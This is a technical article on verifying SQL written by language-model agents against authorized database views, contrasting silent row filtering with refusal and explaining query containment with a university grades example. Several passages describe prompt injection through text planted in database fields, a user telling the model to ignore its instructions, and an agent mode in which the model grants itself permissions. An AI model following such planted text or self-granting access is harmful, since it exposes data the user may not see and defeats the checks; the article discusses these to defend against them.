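# Checking AI-written database queries against authorized views

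## Why check the query instead of trusting the model?

View-based query checking is a way to control access to a database. An administrator defines what each user may see with a small set of stored queries, called views. The user then queries the ordinary tables, and a checker lets a query run only if the permitted data alone is enough to work out its answer. Database researchers developed the method for human users and web applications, but it can also be used for language-model agents. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps. It takes a question in English, writes a database query, runs it and reads the result. The tables it queries often hold far more than the person asking has a right to see.

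The obvious way to keep such an agent within bounds is to tell the model the rules and rely on it to follow them. The alternative is to let the model write any query and have separate software decide whether to allow it before it runs.

### Tables, queries and views

A relational database keeps its data in tables. A table has fixed columns and any number of rows, and each row records one fact. The running example is the course-records database of a small university, which has two tables. Grades holds exam results:

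| student | course | grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | DB | 90 |
| Ben | DB | 70 |
| Cy | DB | 80 |
| Ana | AI | 100 |
| Dee | AI | 60 |

Registered holds who takes which course:

| student | course |
|---|---|
| Ana | DB |
| Ben | DB |
| Cy | DB |
| Ana | AI |
| Dee | AI |
| Ben | OS |

A student always has at most one grade per course, and only for courses the student is registered for. Ben is registered for the operating-systems course (OS) but has no grade in it yet. Base tables are tables like these as the database stores them, before any filtering for a particular user.

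Programs ask for data in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. This query fetches Ana's grade in the databases course:

```sql
SELECT grade
FROM Grades
WHERE student = 'Ana' AND course = 'DB'
```

The `WHERE` line filters the rows, and the `SELECT` line determines which columns to keep, an operation called projection in database theory. The query returns a single row, 90.

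A join combines rows that agree on some value. The rows may come from two tables, or from one table paired with itself, as in this query for everyone who shares a course with Ana:

```sql
SELECT other.student, other.course
FROM Registered me
JOIN Registered other ON other.course = me.course
WHERE me.student = 'Ana'
```

The database pairs each of Ana's two registrations with every registration for the same course. The result contains Ana, Ben and Cy for DB, and Ana and Dee for AI. It excludes Ben's registration for OS because Ana does not take OS.

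A query that uses only selecting, joining and projecting is called a conjunctive query, a name from logic, because its conditions are all linked by "and". Theorists write the class-list query as a rule, Q(s, c) ← Registered(s, c), Registered(Ana, c), which means that the pair (s, c) belongs to the answer if student s takes course c and Ana takes course c. Conjunctive queries exclude negation ("students with no grade"), union ("students in DB or in AI") and aggregates (values computed over many rows, such as a count or an average). But they cover many everyday queries, and much of the theory of query checking deals only with them.

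A view is a query that the database stores under a name, so that people can read its result as if it were a table. An authorized view is one whose result a given user may see, usually with the user's identity as a parameter. The example has three:

```sql
-- V1: the user's own grades
SELECT student, course, grade
FROM Grades
WHERE student = $user

-- V2: the class list of every course the user is registered in
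SELECT other.student, other.course
FROM Registered me
JOIN Registered other ON other.course = me.course
WHERE me.student = $user

-- V3: the average and number of grades for each course
SELECT course, AVG(grade), COUNT(grade)
FROM Grades
GROUP BY course
```

When Ana logs in, her name takes the place of `$user`, and the views have these contents:

| View | Rows that Ana may see |
|---|---|
| V1 | (Ana, DB, 90), (Ana, AI, 100) |
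| V2 | (Ana, DB), (Ben, DB), (Cy, DB), (Ana, AI), (Dee, AI) |
| V3 | (DB, 80, 3), (AI, 80, 2) |

None of the three views shows another student's grade or that Ben takes OS. V1 and V2 are conjunctive queries, but V3 aggregates, so it is not one.

These policies are fairly typical. V1 is nearly identical to MyGrades, a view that *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) uses to explain the subject. V2 has the same form as a rule in *Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) that lets users of a calendar application see all attendees of the events they attend.

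### From a question to SQL and back

Suppose Ana asks the university's assistant how she did in databases. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process in three stages. First, the surrounding software fills in a template with standing instructions, the names and columns of the tables, and Ana's question, then sends the text to the model, which returns SQL. Next, the software extracts the SQL and runs it on the live database. Finally, the software appends the resulting rows to the same text, and the model adds a sentence in English saying that Ana got 90.

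Real agents often repeat this loop. In the tutorial for LangChain, a popular framework for building such assistants, the agent fetches the list of tables, selects the relevant ones, reads their column definitions and writes a query. A language model then checks the query for common mistakes before the agent runs it. If the database returns an error, the agent corrects the query and tries again. Neither safeguard checks whether the user is allowed to see the data, so a valid SQL query for every student's grade can pass both.

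*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes SQL agents with even more freedom. They add, remove and adapt queries until they judge that they have enough data to answer the question. One question from Ana can therefore lead to a series of queries, in which the rows from the first help shape the second. Companies already run such agents on their internal data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) presents one that OpenAI built around its own data and permissions. Employees ask it questions in ordinary language.

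### Why ordinary permissions fall short

Databases have had permissions for decades, but they don't remove the need to check queries. In SQL, an administrator grants an account the right to read a table or some of its columns. Chaudhuri, Dutta and Sudarshan point out in *Fine Grained Authorization Through Predicated Grants* that many applications need finer control than this. For example, a grant on Grades lets Ana read Ben's 70 as well as her own 90, but without the grant she can read neither. Granting access to selected columns doesn't help, because everyone's grades are in the same column. Many databases also offer row-level security, which, as *Compliance in Databases* (2026) explains, adds a per-user filter to each query, but a silently filtered query can give a misleading answer.

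Finer permissions would still have to apply to the right person. A database checks the rights of the account that connects to it, and an agent often connects through an account that is not Ana's. Oracle (2026), in a technical brief for a database security product, explains that organizations keep their users in a separate identity system. Copying every user into the database and keeping the two in step is a nuisance, so applications share one highly privileged service account, and all activity appears to come from that account. Oracle has a commercial interest in the problem, but Pedro and colleagues, who are academics, also find that assistants often hold broad database credentials. If the assistant's account can read all of Grades, so can any query the model writes, whoever asked the question.

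Developers tolerate powerful database accounts in conventional applications because they write the queries beforehand. A programmer decides that the "my grades" page will run one particular query and wraps it in code that checks who is logged in. But Zhang and colleagues note that developers struggle to get this check right everywhere an application accesses the database, and that missing or faulty checks have exposed sensitive data in many production systems. Still, the set of queries is finite, so reviewers can read them and testers can try them. Zhang and colleagues assume that testing will have removed most forbidden queries before an application goes live.

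That assumption fails with an agent, because the query text is new each time and no one sees it before it runs. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, observe that agents increasingly send statements straight to the database, bypassing the application code that used to enforce the rules, and that the code agents run is often written for one task and then discarded. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty more broadly, noting that agents choose their own execution paths while permissions and circumstances may change as they work.

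One could restore the old situation by having the model only pick from a fixed menu of predefined actions, such as a ready-made SQL query with blanks to fill in, a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. This is probably the right choice for a service desk that handles a few standard requests, but it gives up most of the reason for having an agent write SQL, which is to answer questions nobody foresaw. Ana might want to know in which of her courses she beat the average by the widest margin, and a developer is unlikely to have prepared a query for that.

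### Where a bad query comes from

A forbidden query can start with the user. Ana types "list everyone's grade in databases", and the model does what she asks:

```sql
SELECT student, grade
FROM Grades
WHERE course = 'DB'
```

A user can ask for data she shouldn't see without meaning any harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a request to show the distribution of salaries in one department among the ordinary inputs for a SQL agent. That request is routine from the payroll office but may not be appropriate from a curious colleague, and the wording is the same in both cases. A user with worse intentions can also try to make the model disregard its instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore everything it has read so far.

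The model can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it. Suppose Ana asks whether she is above the class average in databases. A careful query computes the average inside the database and returns one number, 80. The query above is careless because it returns all three rows and leaves the model to compute the average. Ana may get the same reply either way, but the careless query takes Ben's and Cy's grades out of the database, and whether they appear in the reply then depends on the model. Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails* describes a similar mistake, in which an assistant added a column of names nobody had requested.

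The remaining source is text that somebody has planted in the data. An agent receives both its instructions and its query results as text, so the model can follow a sentence in a database field as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the assistant, only to add text to a table that the assistant will later read. Pedro and colleagues tested five open-source applications that connect language models to databases, and got at least one such indirect attack to work in each. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They found GPT-4 generally harder to manipulate, but didn't count that as a defence because it depends on how a particular model behaves.

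Stating the rules in the prompt may not be enough, because each query still depends on the model choosing a sound way to apply them. Kalumin and Deshpande ran a small experiment on this, although it dealt with writing data rather than reading it. They took six rules that a database should always satisfy, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor, and asked two 2026 models to write SQL for updates that each rule governs, five times per rule and model. When the prompt did not mention the rules, none of the 60 attempts contained a check. When the prompt spelled out all six, 40 of the 60 attempts contained a check that would have made the statement do nothing on a violation, without an error message. Another 15 would have raised an error, one used the database's general protection against two writers acting at the same moment, and four had no check. Sixty attempts are not many, and a rule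 about who may read a grade is simpler than a rule about concurrent updates, but the way a model applies a rule can also change from one run to the next when it reads data.

Trusting the model also makes the system harder to maintain. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a study of agents that query company databases, argues that if the model that writes the queries also controls what a user may see, every change to the prompt is a possible security regression. Even a developer who rewords an instruction to make the answers friendlier has to test the access rules again.

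A checker that examines the query can work without information about where the query came from. The same SQL could result from Ana's curiosity, the model's carelessness or a planted instruction. The checker uses the query text, the user's identity and the authorized views, so it produces the same result in all three cases. The user's identity must come from somewhere other than the model, because otherwise a planted instruction could change the name along with the query.

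### Asking the tables, checking against the views

Most databases support a simpler way to use views. The administrator gives Ana access to V1, V2 and V3 but not to the base tables, so whoever writes a query for her must write it over the views. *Compliance in Databases* lists the advantages: the rules apply automatically, they stay separate from the queries, and anyone who can read the database's definitions can audit them. A query over the three views also cannot return anything they do not contain.

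The inconvenience falls on the writer of the query. A lecturer, a registrar and Ana all have different views, so the same question needs a different query for each of them. Byun gives this as the reason for a different approach, since programmers would otherwise have to code the interface separately for each user. Zhang and colleagues accept that access through views can express exactly the same policies as their own system. They object only that programmers must work out which views to use for each query.

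Authorization-transparent querying removes that burden. The user writes a query against the base tables, and the system tests whether it can rewrite the query using only the authorized views, as Zhang and Mendelzon describe in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*. The views define what is permitted, but users don't have to query them by name. Zhang and Mendelzon trace the approach to a 1989 paper by Amihai Motro, which proposed authorizing queries by algebraically manipulating view definitions, and to work by Arnon Rosenthal and Edward Sciore around 2000 on data warehouses and federated databases.

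Later research builds on the version that Shariq Rizvi, Alberto Mendelzon, S. Sudarshan and Prasan Roy published in 2004 in *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control*. In Byun's outline of their design, a validity checker first checks each query against the authorized views. If the query passes, the database runs it unchanged on the base tables; otherwise, the user gets a refusal.

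Ana's query for her own grade in databases passes because V1 contains the answer. Her query for the average grade in databases also passes because of V3, even though the query averages over a base table that contains other people's grades. A query that lists every student's grade in the course fails because swapping Ben's and Cy's grades would not change what Ana's views show.

An agent may need transparency less than a programmer does, because a model writes every query afresh and its prompt can name Ana's views instead of the tables. That may well be simpler when the policy is small and the views are few, and it needs no checker. Transparency becomes more useful as the policy grows, because some questions require a combination of views that the writer would have to discover. In the calendar application of Zhang and colleagues, a query for the names of everyone who attends an event with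 the user needs one view for the attendees and another for their names, and the checker finds that combination by itself. Queries over the base tables also stay the same across users and when the administrator changes the policy, so a team can test how well the agent writes SQL separately from what each user may see.

This convenience makes the checker's job much harder. A database that exposes only views just has to check whether an account may read a given view, whereas the checker has to determine whether a query no one has seen before can be answered from the views. If the checker can do this reliably, the limit on the agent no longer depends on which model writes the SQL or what text that model has processed. Does passing the check provably limit what the agent can retrieve?

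## Should a forbidden query be filtered or refused?

What a validity check guarantees depends partly on what happens to the queries that fail it. Most commercial databases narrow a query that exceeds the user's permissions to the data the user may see, then run it and return the result without telling the user that the query was changed. Rizvi and colleagues called this the Truman model, after *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives on a stage set that he takes for the real world. Their own design, the Non-Truman model, either answers a query in full or refuses it.

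Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues express the difference in an equation in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*. Let D be the database, D_u the part of it that user u may access, and Q the query. A Truman system replaces Q with a modified query Q_s such that Q_s(D) = Q(D_u), so a user who asks about the whole database gets an answer based only on the accessible part. A Non-Truman system either returns Q(D) or refuses the query.

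### How a filter gets into a query

The Truman model is thirty years older than its name. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described it for INGRES, an early relational database under construction at Berkeley. An administrator stores a set of rules for each user. Each rule lists some columns of a table and a condition that says in which rows the user may read them. When a query arrives, the system goes through these steps for every table the query uses:

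1. It collects the columns that the query reads from the table, either to display them or to test them in a condition.
2. It finds the user's rules that cover all of those columns.
3. It joins the conditions of those rules with "or", since one applicable rule is enough.
4. It attaches the result to the query's own condition with "and".

Suppose an employee named Smith may see only his own record, and he asks for Jones's salary. The modified query searches for a row whose name is both Jones and Smith. No such row exists, so Smith gets an empty result. Once the query has been modified, the rest of the database can process it without checking access rights again, which made the scheme easy to build.

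Current products work in much the same way. In Oracle's Virtual Private Database, an administrator attaches a function to a table. Whenever a query accesses the table, the database calls the function and adds the condition it returns to the query. Oracle's *Restricting Data Access Using the Virtual Private Database* uses the 1974 term, query modification, and gives the example of John Doe in department 10. When he requests all employees, the database adds the clause `WHERE DEPT = 10`.

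PostgreSQL and SQL Server call their versions row-level security. In PostgreSQL, the university could restrict students to their own grades with two statements:

```sql
ALTER TABLE Grades ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_grades ON Grades
FOR SELECT USING (student = current_user);
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates a policy's expression for each row before it applies the conditions in the user's query, except for functions that are guaranteed not to leak anything. If the administrator enables row security but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows. SQL Server has had a similar feature since 2016. Microsoft's *Row-level security* says that its filters remove rows without notifying the application. In both products, a policy can make a forbidden insert fail with an error, but a query that tries to read forbidden rows returns a shorter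 result.

### The misleading average

Ana asks her agent for the average of all grades at the university, and the agent writes the obvious query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(grade)
FROM Grades
```

With the `own_grades` policy in force, the database in effect runs a different one:

```sql
SELECT AVG(grade)
FROM Grades
WHERE student = 'Ana'
```

The five grades in the table are 90, 70, 80, 100 and 60, so the true average is 80. The modified query averages only Ana's 90 and 100 and returns 95. Like the correct answer, this is a single number with no error or warning. If Ana then asks how her own average compares, the agent finds 95 in both cases and tells her that she is average, when she is 15 points above average.

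A Non-Truman system would return 80, because Ana's authorized views contain enough to work it out. Multiplying each course's average in V3 by its number of grades gives the sum of the grades in that course, so the overall average is

(3 × 80 + 2 × 80) / 5 = 400 / 5 = 80.

The same calculation can be written as a query over the view:

```sql
SELECT SUM(v.average * v.n) / SUM(v.n)
FROM V3 AS v(course, average, n)
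```

The counts are needed to weight the course averages correctly. The plain mean of the two averages is also 80 here, but only because both courses have the same average. Because this rewriting exists, the checker would allow the agent's original query. If the administrator had never defined V3, the checker would refuse the query, and Ana would get no number instead of a wrong one.

Stonebraker and Wong had already noticed the problem. In their example, an employee named Adams may see salaries only in the toy department and asks for the average salary in the company. A filter would give him the toy department's average, which they concede is "probably not what he wants". They therefore let administrators exempt averages over a whole table from filtering, so Adams gets the true average if he asks for it without conditions. If he adds a condition that every employee meets, such as a name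 that comes after "AAAAA" in the alphabet, the exemption no longer applies and he gets the toy department's average again. They accepted that two logically identical queries could give different answers in exchange for flexibility. A programmer who writes a query once can learn to avoid this, but a language model might add a redundant condition one time and leave it out the next.

Filtering can make a maximum misleading, as well as an average. Kanza and colleagues describe a student who asks for the highest grade in her course, receives her own highest grade and may conclude that she is the best in the class. If Ben asked the university's assistant for the highest grade in the databases course, a filter would return his own 70, which is the lowest grade in the course.

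### What makes a filtered answer correct

*On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2007) proposes three criteria for systems that restrict what a query returns. In what follows, A(D, P, Q) is the system's answer to query Q on database D under policy P, and S(D, Q) is the answer without any policy.

- The system is sound if it returns only correct information. Every row of A(D, P, Q) must match a row of S(D, Q), except that the system may mark some cells as unauthorized.
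- It is secure if the answer doesn't depend on anything the policy hides. If D and D′ are two databases that look the same under P, then A(D, P, Q) must equal A(D′, P, Q).
- It is maximum if it returns as much information as the other two criteria allow. Without this requirement, a system that answered every query with an empty table would pass.

The word "sound" has a different meaning for a validity check. A sound check never passes a forbidden query, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues call "secure".

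The answer of 95 breaks soundness, because the true answer contains a single row with the value 80. It doesn't break security, because Ana would still get 95 if Ben's grade changed from 70 to 10, so she learns nothing about him. If the policy includes V3, the filter also fails the maximum criterion, since Ana was entitled to the 80.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that is secure in this sense for single queries is also secure against a series of queries, and against several users who pool their results. This is useful when an agent sends many queries in a row. The result holds because if each answer is the same on D and D′, anything users compute from those answers is the same too. It doesn't cover users who can change the data between queries.

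A filter can also produce rows that don't belong in the answer. Wang and colleagues take an earlier research system that replaced hidden values with NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, and query it for all customers minus those aged 25 or over. One customer, Nick, is 34, but the policy hides his age. Because the system uses NULL in place of his age, it doesn't subtract him and lists him among the customers under 25. The same error could occur at the university. Suppose Ana may see the class list for databases but only her own row in Grades, and her agent asks which students on the course have no grade yet. The filtered query returns Ben and Cy, who both have grades that Ana may not see.

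If a query is conjunctive, removing rows from a table can remove rows from its answer but never add any. The filtered answer may therefore be incomplete, but every row in it is true. If the query uses negation or aggregation, filtering can also produce false rows.

Filtering can be sound. Wang and colleagues knew of no existing method that was both sound and secure, so they designed one. It replaces hidden values with two kinds of placeholder variables instead of NULL, and tracks them while evaluating the query. They proved that the method meets both criteria and showed that it can run on an ordinary database through query modification, though plain row-level security does not work this way.

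### What row and cell rules cannot express

Refusal has a further advantage because the decision is based on views, which can permit the result of a calculation without permitting the data that went into it. Row-level security instead decides which rows a user may see, and some products extend this to single cells. Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed attaching conditions to SQL's ordinary grants so that a forbidden cell would appear as NULL.

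Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar application that should let colleagues see when everyone is busy, but not which events they attend. One table holds the events with their start and end times, and another records who attends which event. To find out when Ben is busy, a query has to join the two tables on the event's identifier. A cell-level policy must therefore make the identifier visible, and anyone who can see it can also look up who is at which meeting. A view avoids the problem by performing the join and leaving the identifier out of its result:

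```sql
SELECT att.UId AS person, ev.StartTime AS busy_from, ev.EndTime AS busy_until
FROM Attendances att
JOIN Events ev ON ev.EId = att.EId
```

The university's three views show the same limits. V1 is easy to write as the row rule `own_grades`. V2 is harder because it would let Ana see a row of Registered if she takes the same course, and to test this the database must look in Registered, the table that the rule protects. *Compliance in Databases* reports that a rule which refers to its own table typically ends in an infinite-recursion error. In PostgreSQL, the administrator can avoid this error by putting the rule inside a specially privileged function.

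No row rule can express V3. A row rule can show Ben's row to Ana or withhold it, but it can't include the row in an average while keeping it hidden. A cell rule could hide the names and show the grades, but Ana would then see that the other two grades in the databases course are 70 and 80, which her views do not reveal.

For the same reason, an administrator can't simply keep a row filter underneath a validity checker as a backup. The checker would approve Ana's query for the overall average because of V3, but the filter would still change the answer from 80 to 95. A database that answers such queries in full has to run them with access to the whole table, so nothing else would stop a forbidden query that the checker approved by mistake.

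### The case for filtering

Database vendors now sell filtering as a safeguard for agents. Oracle's *Deep Data Security FAQ* (2026) describes a feature of the company's current database that restricts access to rows, columns and single cells, using policies that administrators write in SQL. The result omits forbidden rows and shows NULL in place of forbidden values. According to the product's documentation, the policies can depend on a user's role or on circumstances such as location.

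The user's identity reaches the database separately from the query. When Ana logs in, the organization's identity system issues a digitally verifiable token containing her identity and roles. The software that connects the agent to the database sends this token with every SQL statement, and the database checks the token before enforcing the policies that apply to her. The connecting account needs no rights of its own over the tables. This addresses the problem of a shared service account with unlimited access, provided that the token belongs to the person asking.

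Oracle claims that an agent can reach only data its user may see, even if it generates "arbitrary or malicious SQL", because the limit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. This is a claim about security in Wang's sense, not soundness, and a correctly configured filter can plausibly come close to meeting it. Applications can call an Oracle function to check whether a NULL stands for a hidden value or a missing one, but an agent might not call it, and the function can't be used on a row that the filter has removed. Replacing other students' grades with NULL wouldn't correct Ana's average either, because SQL skips NULLs when it computes an average, so she would still get 95.

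Still, filtering is already available in the databases that most organizations use, and it is usually fast. Stonebraker and Wong expected the slowdown to be negligible in most cases, and pointed out that an added condition can even speed a query up by letting the database use an index. Oracle also calls the performance impact of its product negligible, but adds that much depends on how administrators write the conditions. Measurements on PostgreSQL in *Compliance in Databases* support the claim for simple policies, such as a single comparison, but not for complicated ones. Hiding a self-contradictory policy inside a function, where the database couldn't optimize it, made the query take 55 times as long as it did with the same conditions outside the function. Even so, adding a condition is much easier than deciding whether a set of views can answer an arbitrary query.

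A filter also always returns something, often what the user wanted. When Ana says "show me the grades", she probably means her own. If her agent writes `SELECT * FROM Grades`, a filtering database returns her two rows, while a checker refuses the query until the agent adds `WHERE student = 'Ana'`. For lists like this, filtering is convenient and returns nothing false.

PostgreSQL has a setting that turns filtering into refusal. If an administrator sets `row_security` to off, the policies stay in force, but any query whose result they would filter fails with an error. PostgreSQL's developers recommend this for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous. The setting doesn't replace a validity check, because it can reject a query whose answer a view such as V3 would permit.

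### What each choice does to an agent

An agent is arguably one of those readers. It turns query results into statements, and an incomplete result can become a false statement. If the agent asks who has a grade in databases and gets back one row, it may well tell Ana that she is the only one.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) is a set of tests for this kind of failure. Its tasks divide the evidence by access rights, and its scoring covers whether the agent reports what is missing. Its main practical conclusion is that "silent filtering is unsafe", because a system can enforce every permission correctly and still mislead people about how complete its answer is. The benchmark uses documents, but the same problem arises with rows in a table.

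Models can report an empty result as a firm answer even after listing reasons to doubt it. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined online services that fail without an error message when agents use them as tools. In one test, a search for people in engineering roles at US companies returned nothing. A model listed three possible explanations, including gaps in the database's coverage, but still answered "0 people found". In another, models looking for security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" and got zero each time, because the service filed those people under "it". One model eventually dropped the filter and received more than 42 million rows. None of these failures involved access rights, but an agent cannot distinguish such empty results from those produced by a row filter. The last case also shows an advantage of row-level security, which would have stayed in place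 however the model rewrote its query.

Refusals can also waste effort, since an agent may repeat a forbidden request. *LEANGUARD* (2026) measured this with five models whose tool calls passed through a checker. When the checker gave no reason for a denial, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts each. With an explanation, this fell to 1.4. Across all five models, explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. They also raised the share of denied actions that the agent later corrected, for instance by obtaining a missing confirmation, from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance, and one model did worse.

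*FactGate* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. It describes a gateway that limits how much data an agent can extract during a task. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 answered questions about a ten-row table of expenses, with no description of the restrictions in the prompt. In one arm, PostgreSQL's row-level security limited the agent to its department. In the other, the gateway could refuse queries and return a code for the reason. Under row-level security, the agent listed more data than its task required. The gateway refused that listing in all nine runs of the task. Each time, the agent read the code, added the condition that the task called for (amounts of at least 1,000) and got its answer, in a median of five steps. The experiment had only 36 runs on a tiny table, but it suggests that current models can use a refusal to write a better query.

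How developers tell the agent to react to a refusal also matters. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, offers four settings. In the first three, the agent can ask the user for permission, skip the forbidden step and suggest a workaround, or have a language model propose the missing permissions for the user to approve. In the fourth, called "YOLO", the model grants the permissions itself and the agent retries until it gets through. *AC4A* warns that prompt injection could manipulate a model that writes permissions. Automatic granting would defeat the purpose of a checker, whose decisions are supposed to be independent of anything the model has read.

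A refusal with a reason therefore seems the better default for an agent, at least for queries that aggregate or negate. If Ana's agent asked for every grade in databases and was told that individual grades are off limits but course averages are available, it could ask for the averages instead. The message should depend only on the query and the view definitions, since an explanation that drew on hidden data could leak it. Refusal also makes the checker's accuracy more important. If the checker overlooked the calculation from V3 and refused the query for the overall average, the agent would try to get around a restriction that doesn't exist.

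## When can a query be answered from the authorized views?

A checker needs an exact test for which queries to refuse. Rizvi and colleagues proposed one called unconditional validity. In Byun's summary, a query is unconditionally valid if another query, using only the authorized views, returns the same result on every possible state of the database. Because the definition covers every state, the checker can decide from the query text, the view definitions and the user's name, without looking at the data.

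The problem of answering queries from views is older than its use in access control. Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015), in *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, trace it to a paper from 1985. The usual motive was speed, and Levy, in *Answering Queries Using Views*, describes the task as finding efficient ways to answer a query from stored view results without going back to the tables. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, in *Views and Queries*, point out that the same question arises in security, where an administrator wants to be sure that the published views are not enough to answer the secret queries.

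### Recognizing the same query in different words

A language model rarely writes a query the way the administrator wrote the view, so the checker must be able to tell when two different texts always give the same answer. Suppose Ana asks who her classmates are, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT b.student, b.course
FROM Registered me
JOIN Registered a ON a.course = me.course
JOIN Registered b ON b.course = a.course
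WHERE me.student = 'Ana'
```

The join with `a` is needless. It goes from Ana's course to some student on the course, and from there back to the same course. Rule notation makes the structure easier to see. Here are the model's query and the definition of V2 with Ana's name filled in:

Q(s, c) ← Registered(Ana, c), Registered(x, c), Registered(s, c)

V2(s, c) ← Registered(Ana, c), Registered(s, c)

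The part to the left of the arrow is the head, which gives the form of the result. The part to the right is the body, and each condition in it is an atom. Lowercase letters are variables, and names such as Ana are constants. To evaluate a rule, the database looks for values of the variables that turn every atom into a row it holds. Each such set of values puts one row into the answer. The variable x occurs only in the body of Q, so its value doesn't appear in the result.

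Query A is contained in query B if, on every database, B returns every row that A returns. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other. Nobody can check containment by running the queries on every database, because there are infinitely many. In 1977, Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved that, for conjunctive queries, comparing the text of the two queries is enough.

The comparison uses a containment mapping. Zhang and Mendelzon define a containment mapping from B to A as one that assigns a variable or constant of A to each variable of B, leaves constants unchanged, and turns every atom in the body of B into an atom in the body of A. By the Chandra–Merlin theorem, A is contained in B exactly when there is such a mapping that also turns the head of B into the head of A. The mapping runs in the opposite direction to the containment.

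From V2 to Q, the mapping can leave s and c unchanged, because both atoms of V2 also occur in Q. Q is therefore contained in V2, as one would expect of a query with an extra condition. From Q to V2, the mapping again leaves s and c unchanged, but x has to go somewhere, and Ana will do:

| Atom of Q | Atom of V2 that it becomes |
|---|---|
| Registered(Ana, c) | Registered(Ana, c) |
| Registered(x, c) | Registered(Ana, c) |
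| Registered(s, c) | Registered(s, c) |

The unnecessary join can be mapped onto Ana's own registration, so V2 is also contained in Q. The two are therefore equivalent, and the checker can allow the model's query.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose there is a mapping from B to A. Each row in A's answer comes from a choice of values for A's variables that turns all of A's atoms into rows of the database. We can give each variable of B the value of the variable or constant it maps to. Each atom of B then becomes the same database row as the atom of A it maps to, so B returns the same result row.

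For the other half, we build a small database from A by treating its variables as ordinary values. For the model's query, this database has a table Registered with the rows (Ana, c), (x, c) and (s, c), where c stands for a course and x and s for two students. *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules* (Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues, 2024) calls this the canonical database of the query. On this database A returns its own head, which here is the row (s, c). If A is contained in B, then B must return that row too. B can return it only if B's atoms match rows of the canonical database, and this match is a containment mapping. Checking whether B returns the row on this one database is therefore enough to decide whether A is contained in B on all databases.

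In the theorem, an answer is a set of rows, but SQL keeps duplicates unless the query contains `DISTINCT`. Without it, the model's query would return 13 rows (nine for the databases course and four for AI) instead of five, because each classmate would appear once for every student on the course. These copies reveal only class sizes, which Ana can already count in V2. In other queries, the number of copies could reveal information that isn't in the views, so a checker based on sets must either account for duplicates or require `DISTINCT`.

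### Why a list of permitted columns is not enough

A simpler guard would look up which tables and columns a query uses and compare them with a list. A small change to the model's query shows the difficulty. If the last join reads `ON b.student = a.student`, the query no longer returns to Ana's course. It follows each classmate to all of that classmate's courses:

P(s, d) ← Registered(Ana, c), Registered(s, c), Registered(s, d)

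The result includes (Ben, OS), which isn't in any of Ana's views. A containment mapping from V2 to P would have to map the head (s, c) to (s, d), and so replace c with d throughout. That would turn the atom Registered(Ana, c) into Registered(Ana, d), which P doesn't contain. No such mapping exists, so P is not contained in V2.

Both versions read the same table and the same two columns, join the table with itself twice, and filter on Ana's name, so a list of allowed table and column names that permits one also permits the other. Forbidding the column `course` would stop P, but it would also stop Ana from asking for her own class lists. The two versions differ in how their variables connect the atoms, which a list of names cannot record.

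### Finding a rewriting

The classmates query matched a single view, but many queries require combining several views. A rewriting of a query Q is a query R over the views that gives the same answer as Q on every database. If V(D) is the contents of the views on database D, the condition is Q(D) = R(V(D)) for every D.

Ana asks for her grade in each course she is registered in, and the model writes a query that amounts to this rule:

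Q(c, g) ← Registered(Ana, c), Grades(Ana, c, g)

The checker can establish that the query is valid in three steps.

1. It proposes a query over the views: R(c, g) ← V1(Ana, c, g), V2(Ana, c).
2. It replaces each view with its definition, which is called unfolding. V1(Ana, c, g) becomes Grades(Ana, c, g). V2(Ana, c) becomes Registered(Ana, c) twice over, because Ana is both the user and the student whose row the query wants. The unfolded rule is R′(c, g) ← Grades(Ana, c, g), Registered(Ana, c), Registered(Ana, c).
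3. It tests containment both ways between R′ and Q. The mapping that leaves every variable unchanged works in both directions, so the two are equivalent.

The database then runs the original query and returns (DB, 90) and (AI, 100). It doesn't need to run R, which is only used to prove that the views contain the answer.

A view's definition may use a variable that is missing from its head. When unfolding such a view, the checker must give that variable a new name each time the view occurs, because two rows of the view may come from different hidden values.

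Nash and colleagues describe a recipe for the first step, finding a candidate rewriting. The checker builds the canonical database of Q, which has one row (Ana, c) in Registered and one row (Ana, c, g) in Grades, and evaluates the views on it. V1 returns (Ana, c, g) and V2 returns (Ana, c). Joining all the rows that the views return gives the R above. Nash and colleagues show that if a conjunctive query has any conjunctive rewriting over conjunctive views, the candidate from this recipe is also a rewriting, so if it fails, no other conjunctive candidate will work. Q is always contained in the unfolded candidate, so the checker only has to test whether the unfolded candidate is contained in Q.

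Some rewritings exist only because the data satisfy certain rules. Suppose the administrator had defined V1 but not V2. The candidate would then be R(c, g) ← V1(Ana, c, g), which unfolds to Grades(Ana, c, g). This isn't equivalent to Q, because the unfolding has no atom to which a mapping from Q could send Registered(Ana, c). In an arbitrary database, Ana might have a grade in a course she never registered for, and R would return that grade but Q would not.

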